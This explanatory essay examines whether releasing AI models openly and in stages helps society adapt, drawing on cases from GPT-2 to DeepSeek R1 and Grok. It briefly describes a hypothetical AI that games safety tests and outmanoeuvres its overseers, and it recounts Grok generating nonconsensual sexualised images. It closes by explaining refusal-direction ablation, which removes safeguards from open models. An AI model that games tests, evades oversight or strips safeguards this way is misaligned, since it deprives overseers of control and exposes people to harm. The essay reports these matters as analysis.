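# Does releasing AI models openly, step by step, help society adapt?

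## What does it mean to say that open release helps society adapt?

Some AI developers and researchers argue that developers should release each new level of AI capability openly and in steps. Banks, schools, newspapers, security teams and ordinary readers would then encounter a weak version first, learn what it can do, and change their habits before a stronger one arrives. The idea goes back to 2019, when OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide what to do with a text generator it thought people might abuse. Since then, companies that keep their best models on their own servers and companies that give their models away have both relied on the idea.

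An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the file. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own hardware and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers. People use it through an app or a programming interface (an API), so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. Staged release means widening access in steps, with an assessment after each one. The steps can go from small models to large ones, or from a few chosen researchers to everybody. A staged release may end in open weights or stop at a hosted product, and people who praise gradual release do not always have the same endpoint in mind.

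### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few lines, it could often carry on coherently for a page. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, abuse on social media and spam.

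In February OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It did not present the decision as the first stage of a release. It adopted the phrase "staged release" in May, when it revised its stance on withholding the model, as MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society, and evaluate the effects of release after each stage.

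| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models with researchers, and a first report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and the final report |

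Four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI on the larger models before their public release. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what they and these partners had learned.

To look for misuse, Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found users talking about misusing GPT-2 but none doing it, and the talk had dwindled by mid-May. Most of these users showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could learn little this way about state-backed groups, which are much harder to observe. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 (giving it a short further round of training) on extremist writing and getting usable propaganda for four ideologies.

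OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate at recognising text from the full model in a test where half the samples were synthetic. Its flags would be less reliable where synthetic text is rarer. If one post in a hundred were synthetic and the detector erred 5% of the time in each direction, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones, roughly five false accusations for every correct one. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

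Detectors trained on the output of large models worked well on small models, but detectors trained on the output of small models did worse on large ones. Releasing models from small to large therefore gives defenders the less useful training data first. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by publishing samples from all four model sizes in May, six months before it released the full model.

When OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 in November, it pointed to the lack of strong evidence of misuse and to a survey by researchers at Cornell University in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last step seemed to add little credibility. Withholding the model also offered less protection over time, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups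 that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI finished its plan partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

The example is weak evidence about adaptation. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine-month delay may have given researchers "time to adapt and react" and given the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it reads, but they didn't measure either effect. The closest thing to a measurement was the Cornell work, where readers who noticed errors in GPT-2's articles often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The harmless outcome could mean that the staging worked or that GPT-2 was too limited to do much damage.

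### Iterative deployment

OpenAI had made staged release famous with GPT-2, but in 2020 it released its next model, the far more capable GPT-3, only through an API on its own servers. One reason was commercial, as the income would pay for research. The other was safety, because OpenAI could broaden access gradually and narrow it again if harmful uses appeared, which open weights do not allow.

OpenAI set out the general doctrine in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans and argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI reasoned that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. It also lets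 developers learn. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, OpenAI argued, so a plan made without real-world experience would probably be wrong too, and releasing weaker systems first avoids having only one chance to get things right. The document mentions APIs and open-sourcing together as ways of getting models used. It also says that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

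By the following year, "iterative deployment" had become the settled name for putting successively more capable AI into public use so that developers and society learn from each version. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on models with widely available weights, OpenAI (2024) replied that it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment in both product releases and weight releases. But its own examples show a difference between the two. Together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, those hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have monitored them.

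In the same comment, OpenAI suggested that if tests showed a model posed severe risks, the developer might first warn infrastructure operators or limit access, so that defences were in place before wide release. Society would then have to adapt before the release, whereas in the 2023 version the release is what gets society to adapt.

Even people who worked on GPT-2 disagree about what its release showed. OpenAI later described the 2019 delay in releasing the model as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, objected that the gradual release was already iterative deployment and was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

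### The argument in the hands of open-model advocates

In August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Parmy Olson, in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2022), described using it to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing and of the Palace of Westminster on fire. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, told Olson that fake images were going to multiply anyway and that people would adjust. Once everyone knew that a phone could produce such a picture in a second, he argued, they would assume that a suspicious one was "probably just created". This is a loose adaptation argument, because it includes no assessment between steps and no account of how long the adjustment takes. Mostaque's main motive, though, was to stop a few people in Silicon Valley from controlling the technology.

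Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, made a more careful case to the NTIA. It argued that open development gives outsiders time to question design choices while a system is still taking shape, whereas a company that builds in private and then distributes quickly can disrupt a whole sector at once. Its example was ChatGPT, a hosted product that left universities scrambling to deal with cheating. On this view, public understanding of the technology is what grows gradually, and publishing weights is one way to add to it. Hugging Face also conceded that development can move faster than society can respond, and that rapid, large-scale release adds to the risk whether or not the model is open.

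Meta (2024), which owns Facebook and develops the open Llama models, relied mostly on a different claim, that many outsiders find flaws faster than an in-house team. But it too described a "progressive approach to releases", in which Llama went first to researchers and later to the general public under a permissive licence. It acknowledged that a developer cannot patch an open model the way it patches ordinary software, and it had withheld the weights of Audiobox, an audio generator, from the public because it worried about voice impersonation.

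There are reasons to release models openly other than helping society adapt. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI (2024) cites transparency, competition, cheaper innovation and privacy. Any of these could justify a release that did nothing for adaptation.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It describes harm as arising in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Changing what developers build or who gets access affects the first two steps, while adaptation affects the last three, through avoidance, defence and remedy.

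For example, a criminal could use a new model to write thousands of convincing spear phishing messages, each meant to deceive one particular person.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. A company can keep staff names and contact details off the web, and governments can pursue offenders visibly enough to deter others.
- Defence accepts that the messages will arrive and tries to make them fail. Spam filters and staff training help, and so does a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
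- Remedy begins once the criminal has got in. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay on the same framework, gives insurance and compensation for victims as examples.

A rough formula shows how avoidance, defence and remedy fit together: expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success. With made-up figures, 100,000 messages, a success rate of one in a thousand and a loss of $10,000 per success come to $1 million. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve a different factor, the harm drops to $125,000. If an open release then multiplies the number of messages by ten, the harm rises to $1.25 million. That is more than at the start, even though society has adapted very well by the definition, since the harm would have been $10 million without adaptation. So evidence that people adapted does not settle whether the release did more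 good than harm.

Adaptation also takes organised work. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and evaluate possible responses, then put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. For phishing, a bank might test what a new model can write, compare better filters with stricter login rules, adopt one of them and count break-ins afterwards.

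In this framework, staged release affects how a capability spreads, so it does not itself count as adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society time to go through the adaptation cycle. A leak can cut that time short, as when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online a week after researchers got access. Bernardi and colleagues also value open models, but in their account adaptation makes openness safer. The case for open release as a route to adaptation also requires that openness help society adapt.

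### Five conditions

For open release to help society adapt, five things have to be true. Four of them apply to any gradual release, hosted or open. The other, listed fourth below, separates a case for open weights from a case for gradual release in general.

1. Exposure has to inform people and move them to act. Part of the appeal of release is that it shrinks the capability overhang, meaning ability that already exists but that people do not yet use or know about. Knowing is not enough, however, and people can also learn the wrong lesson. Bernardi and colleagues note that where the public cannot tell real media from fake, public figures can dismiss genuine evidence against them.

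2. Institutions have to respond before the next step. GPT-2's stages came about three months apart. Smoking is a sobering comparison, since Bernardi and colleagues point out that countermeasures took decades after the harm was widely understood. What counts is the adaptation buffer, the time between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available.

3. The response has to keep working against stronger systems. Training staff to look for clumsy wording loses its value once models write fluently. Meta's suggestion of login credentials that nobody can copy holds up much better, because it does not matter who or what wrote the message.

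4. Open weights have to add something that hosted access does not. Nearly everything in OpenAI's 2023 argument works for a hosted product, which the developer can also withdraw. Advocates of open release therefore need to name something that defenders, researchers or the public can do only with the weights, and show that it is worth giving up that control.

5. The harm at each step has to be survivable. Learning from experience presupposes that a mistake leaves enough time and capacity to correct it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly, and a developer that has published the weights has no way to end the exposure while everyone else catches up.

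## Why would hidden AI capability be dangerous?

Institutions prepare for abilities they know about. If an AI system's real ability stays hidden for a year and then comes into wide use within a week, society has a week to adapt, however gradual the underlying progress was. This hidden ability is called a capability overhang. It can build up in computer chips that could run far more AI than they do now, in models whose users haven't yet learned to get the best out of them, and in companies that keep their strongest models to themselves. Publishing model weights affects each of these differently, and may even make the sudden jump in capability bigger where chips are plentiful.

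### Unused computing power

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The number of systems running can then jump because the software can be copied onto that hardware. To use invented figures, if one copy of a new system needs 100 chips and the world has 1,000 suitable ones, ten copies can run, and the system stays rare for a while. With a million chips, 10,000 copies could be running soon after the first.

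Something similar happened after the launch of ChatGPT, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to designs better suited to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. By May 2026 the spare capacity had given way to a shortage, and rents were rising even for four-year-old chips. In a shortage there are no idle chips to draw on, but a company can still move its chips from an old model to a new one overnight.

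Hardware overhang also comes up in debates about pausing AI. If developers stopped for five years while chips kept improving, the first training runs afterwards could be much larger than any before, and capability might jump back to its old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technical progress in late 2023 and found no good example of this pattern. The closest was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963, when somebody put a jet engine, by then well developed for aircraft, into a car. The record then rose rapidly for two years before stalling again.

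Catch-up growth is rare, for plausible reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people move elsewhere, and chipmakers would improve AI chips more slowly if they lost their AI customers. The rarity of catch-up growth is decent evidence against expecting a leap after a pause. It is weaker evidence about copying, because someone has to build a jet engine for every car, while software can be copied to any machine that can run it.

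Open release does little to shrink this overhang. Everyone who owns suitable chips can run the new model on the same day, so if hardware is abundant, the release itself can cause a sudden jump in capability.

### Ability that better tools bring out

A model's test score depends on the instructions, tools, time and scaffold that testers give it. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model its task and carries out its actions. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and how it could perform with better support.

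In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such improvements by how much extra computing power in training would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. When a technique required further training, the added cost was typically less than 1% of the original training cost. A model that millions of people already use could therefore improve as much as it would from a large new training run, without anyone releasing a new model.

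More recent experiments suggest that the gap has not closed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models much larger allowances of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the allowance from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, increasing it from 64,000 to 5 million raised scores by an average of 11.9 points. But scores on a software engineering test and a medical test each changed by only about 0.3 points.

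On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a test with a small fixed token budget may understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones.

These gains are partly due to generous marking. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and credited it if any one was right. In half the runs of the main experiment, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. Hackers get this kind of feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but people asking a chatbot for medical advice don't.

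The choice of scaffold can matter even more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher on the harder questions with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault; if they count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the scaffold's effect. This hardly matters for hidden capability, because an outsider can supply better tools as easily as a better scaffold.

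*Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts that the evaluation group METR also found this on certain tasks where a model acts over many steps: differences due to elicitation were much larger than differences between versions of a model. A regulator who relies on one published score could miss more ability than the next release will add.

This overhang is the best argument for open release, because thousands of people with the weights will try things the developer never thought of. But if they find a dangerous ability, the developer cannot recall the model.

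### Ability known only inside a company

When a company releases a model, users report faults, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only by employees produces none of these signals. Internal models may also do more than public ones. Companies often let staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and can give these models access to private code or let them start training runs.

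It is also unclear whether companies test internal models as thoroughly as those they publish. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that without thorough testing, a company will tend to discover problems only after something has failed, while its staff increasingly rely on the system. The report says this is partly speculation, because outsiders can see so little of what happens inside companies.

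The law provides only partial oversight of AI that companies use internally. According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither state can independently verify them. A bill before the US Congress would let regulators demand code and weights, but it would enforce its rules only when a company releases a system externally.

A gap between a company's internal and public models can produce a sudden jump in what the public sees, even if the company keeps to its usual release schedule and hides nothing on purpose. Suppose the public always gets a model three months after the staff do. If AI makes the company's research three times as fast, that three-month delay will cover what used to be nine months of progress, and each release will feel three times as large to everyone outside.

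### Is it worth speeding up now to avoid a jump later?

One drawback of revealing an overhang is that people who learn what AI can do may put more money and effort into building it. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) gives a rough estimate of how large this drawback is. Christiano, who helped develop the main method of training AI on human feedback, was writing about language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps.

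Christiano argues that if companies spend billions on training models and only millions on turning them into agents, many easy improvements to agents will be left over. Once agents become profitable, companies will rush to make those improvements. Making some of them early speeds up progress now but leaves fewer for later, when the pace will matter more.

Let r be the number of days that society gets back later for each day of progress brought forward now, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. Society gives up one day and receives r days worth v each, so

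net gain = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He suggested a v of about 2, and much more in many cases, because safety researchers could then study systems that were actually dangerous and governments would take the problem more seriously. The table also includes a v of 4 to show how much depends on v.

| Days returned later (r) | Net gain if v = 2 | Net gain if v = 4 |
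|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Under Christiano's central estimates, the gains and losses to society cancel out, so he described himself as ambivalent about speeding up agents and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety. A footnote adds that r can be negative and must average 0 across all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by a day just brings the future a day closer. He expected r to be positive for software and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips.

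His firm conclusion was that evaluators should publish test results, methods and descriptions of what agents could and couldn't do. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harm from faster progress. He did not discuss releasing model weights. Anyone applying his numbers to weights would have to estimate r again and include the misuse that weights make possible but test reports don't.

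The best-known reply came out some months before the calculation. In January 2023, Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* had defended his work on learning from human feedback, partly by arguing that holding back such techniques creates an overhang and leads to more abrupt change later. The AI company Conjecture replied in February with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023).

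Conjecture's main objection is that removing an overhang and discovering a new capability are the same activity. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years, and progress was much slower until the wider world learned of it and laboratories began training models to use it. Christiano later disputed this history. He said several people found the trick independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it didn't spread because few people had access to the model and the trick didn't yet work very well. If he is right, keeping quiet about the trick did very little to delay progress, whereas Conjecture's account implies a delay of years.

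Conjecture also argued that because progress is exponential, a small early push has large effects later and could bring a catastrophe significantly closer. The mathematics supports only part of this. If capability grows as C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, a push worth d days of progress changes it to C₀eᵏ⁽ᵗ⁺ᵈ⁾. Every later milestone then arrives exactly d days sooner, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. In Christiano's terms, r is then 0 and the trade loses a full day whatever v is, which is still bad enough to support Conjecture's concern. To show that the loss of time grows, Conjecture would need some further effect, such as early excitement attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

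Finally, Conjecture argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want faster progress. Money and prestige already reward speed, so people will find plausible reasons for it more easily than reasons against it, and one group can act on those reasons without anyone else's consent. This argument has some force because Christiano's own range for r includes values that imply a clear loss and values that imply a clear gain. His calculation shows what one would have to believe to support speeding up, but it can't settle whether to do so.

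### The case against delaying public release

In May 2026, only Anthropic's own engineers could use its strongest model, Claude Mythos, for general work, as Second Thoughts noted. Around late June, a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a personal essay called *Beware delaying public deployment*. It advised against delaying a model's public release without also slowing development and internal use.

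The essay is mainly about two dangers: an AI that takes power for goals no human chose, and a small group that uses AI to take power for itself. In either case, the harm might appear only after a public release, but its cause would lie earlier. A company first uses a model internally to help build the next one, so the internal model's goals shape its successor's. If safety tests delay only the public release, the internal model keeps doing this work. Meanwhile, the gap between internal and public models widens, and outsiders have less time to understand what is coming.

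The essay argues that refusing to release a dangerous model probably would not work if the system were capable of taking over. Such a system might behave well in tests to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would also push the company towards release, and a rival might steal the weights. For models that can do nearly all AI research themselves, the essay proposes reversing the usual order, so that companies release them publicly before using them for internal research.

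Delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short run, when the first models arrive that could help someone carry out a catastrophic biological or cyber attack. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use also teaches society about the risks and gives more defenders access. A company could instead keep its public models permanently far behind its best ones, so that selected defenders always have better AI than attackers. The author accepts that this might be the best strategy against misuse, but it would be expensive and take discipline. If the public models ever caught up in one jump, society would also be poorly prepared.

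The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of public release. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its output. That brings powerful AI closer and shrinks the leading developer's advantage, which it might otherwise use to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside, and suggests that developers could block the use of their models for frontier AI research.

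Such a block would not stay in place on an open model, so the objection about faster research is stronger against open release than against the releases the essay describes. Like OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release, the essay's argument mostly applies to hosted products too. It is therefore a much weaker reason to publish weights than to worry about secrecy, for which it is a good one.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

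All of this assumes that people notice what a company releases. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, a hosted reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. The wider public paid little attention for a week. Then, on 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company until then.

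Almost all of the news that Monday was already public. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November. On 26 December it had published the weights of V3, the model it built R1 on, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier.

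People were surprised that a Chinese company had come so close to the American leaders using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, and apparently for so little money. Many misread the $5.6 million figure, which covered only the final training run for V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. Investors nevertheless feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. Nvidia's stock rebounded about 9% the next day.

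Governments responded mostly to the app and to the rivalry with China. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and leaders of the House committee on China pressed for tighter controls on chip exports. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government use. These measures did little about copies of R1 running on people's own computers, or about what a reasoning model might help people do.

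Releasing the weights openly probably made the shock bigger, because a rival model that anyone could download and run for the price of the hardware threatened American companies' profits more than another chatbot would have. But the timing suggests that the release was not the immediate trigger. The weights had already been available for a week, and V3's for a month. In the meantime, DeepSeek's free hosted app had climbed to the top of Apple's US download chart.

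Openness also helped to shorten the confusion. Outsiders could run the model, and DeepSeek explained in its paper how it had trained R1 with automatic rewards for correct answers, a method whose details OpenAI had kept private for o1. Within days, researchers were reproducing parts of the work on small models. If DeepSeek had kept R1 private and continued developing it, a stronger successor might have appeared with less warning. But the app alone would have revealed most of R1's ability, so releasing the weights helped more by letting people check DeepSeek's claims than by showing what the model could do.

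## Does society need the weights, or is a hosted product enough?

Society adapts to a new AI capability as ordinary users become familiar with it, politicians start paying attention to it, outside researchers study it, and defenders use it. A hosted product can help with all of these to some degree, so the case for publishing weights depends on where weights would help noticeably more.

### OpenAI's move from weights to an API

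GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI opened it to selected developers through an API, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI later told the NTIA that it wanted to be able to adjust access because it found it hard to predict what people would build on the model. Another reason it gave, in 2020, was that models this large cost so much to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used the weights.

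OpenAI still released the weights of some later models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It also told the NTIA that open weights help academics study the insides of models and let people run and modify models on their own devices.

Running the largest open models is still expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible, and prices the hardware for two large open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, about $200,000 before the cost of servers. DeepSeek V3 needed eight of the larger H200s, about $256,000. The biggest open models have grown a lot since then. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). At one byte per parameter,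 the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 H200s, which would cost about $640,000 at the 2025 price. Compressed versions need less hardware, and anyone can rent chips by the hour, but most people who try a model this large will use somebody else's computers.

### ChatGPT and public familiarity

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Developers had been using similar models through its API for most of that year. ChatGPT mainly added a chat window and some training in how to hold a conversation. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

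Institutions that had ignored GPT-3 for two years responded to ChatGPT within months. New York City's public schools blocked it in January and lifted the block in May. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took the service offline there, added age checks and a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and restored it four weeks later. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In June, the European Parliament added obligations for the makers of general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

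Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. That November, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests these models. The change was announced at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT was not the only cause, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4, also as a hosted product, in March, and well-known researchers were issuing public warnings.

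The audience for hosted AI products has kept growing. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Because hosted products already reach so many people, releasing weights adds little to public familiarity with AI. Weights do let people use a model offline or without a company's rules, and small open models run on an ordinary computer. But releasing them also exposes people to abuse that the developer can no longer stop.

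ChatGPT is an awkward example for supporters of gradual exposure, though. OpenAI widened access to GPT-3 slowly and carefully, and hardly anyone outside the software industry adapted in response. Broader adaptation came after ChatGPT suddenly let many more people see what the technology did.

### What brings politicians in

The events of 2023 suggest that politicians don't need weights to take an interest in AI either. Hosted products give them examples that voters recognise and a company they can summon to a hearing. Even the robocall that imitated President Biden in January 2024 was apparently made with a hosted voice service.

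Open releases draw attention to how far a capability can spread beyond anyone's control, which a hosted product cannot demonstrate. Stanford HAI reported that by August 2026 the US administration was considering whether to extend its scrutiny of new models to Chinese open models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter against "premature restrictions". This political attention is a real gain, but much of it goes to a problem that open release creates. Officials also have few ways to act on what they learn, because they can't recall copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

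### Grok, January 2026

Hosting protects people only if the host uses its control. Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok through its own app and website and through an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, when xAI owned X, users began asking the account to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

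Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Neither of the group's numbers is exact, because it counted swimwear as sexualised and extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000. Both estimates of the total are still far larger than the 43,000 fake sexual videos that one of the largest forums for them hosted at its peak.

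Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok around the same time. All three restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia and the Philippines after receiving assurances about safeguards. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case on whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

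X could change the service for everyone at once, and to some extent it did. On 8 January it restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images. On 14 January it announced that it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make such pictures the next morning. The new limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website.

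For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok with requests that often stated that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. So hosts already had tools that could prevent this kind of abuse, and xAI had chosen not to use them fully.

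Forcing a reluctant host to act took much longer. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Act mostly covers material that users share or find through a search. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards. According to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, the commissioner recommended suspending the tool until the companies had fixed it, and they refused. Ofcom's case was still open in October, without findings, although X had fixed a separate fault in its age checks as soon as Ofcom pointed it out, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

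Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had mentioned Grok as a risk, and asked whether Europe needed new rules or only better enforcement. Since 2 December 2026, a new EU rule has banned AI systems that make such images. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban also covers general systems that could foreseeably make them, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

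If xAI had published the image model's weights, the January restrictions would not have affected downloaded copies, and the Canadian recommendation would have been pointless. But open weights alone would not have produced so many images. Grok was free, needed only a one-sentence request, and posted its pictures to a huge audience, often under the victim's own photograph. A careless host can do more damage in a week than an open model that people have to install, but someone can still make the host stop.

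### What only the weights show

The public could count Grok's images because the account posted them openly, but nobody outside the company could count those made in the app. With hosted access, outsiders see only what the provider permits, for as long as it permits it. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide filters that distort how well a model seems to perform, and that the provider can replace the model without notice. Access can also end entirely. In 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Researchers working with a downloaded model could have continued their experiments.

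With the weights, a researcher can find out what a model does once its safeguards are gone, how it works inside, and how further training changes it. An experiment on refusals shows how closely the first two are related. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless instructions and recorded their activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. Subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones gave a direction d. They then removed that direction from every activation h:

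h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is d scaled to length 1. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. The researchers could not have learned from an ordinary chat window that such a broad safeguard depended on something so simple. The finding also gives people a cheap way to remove the safeguards from open models, so this kind of study carries a risk.

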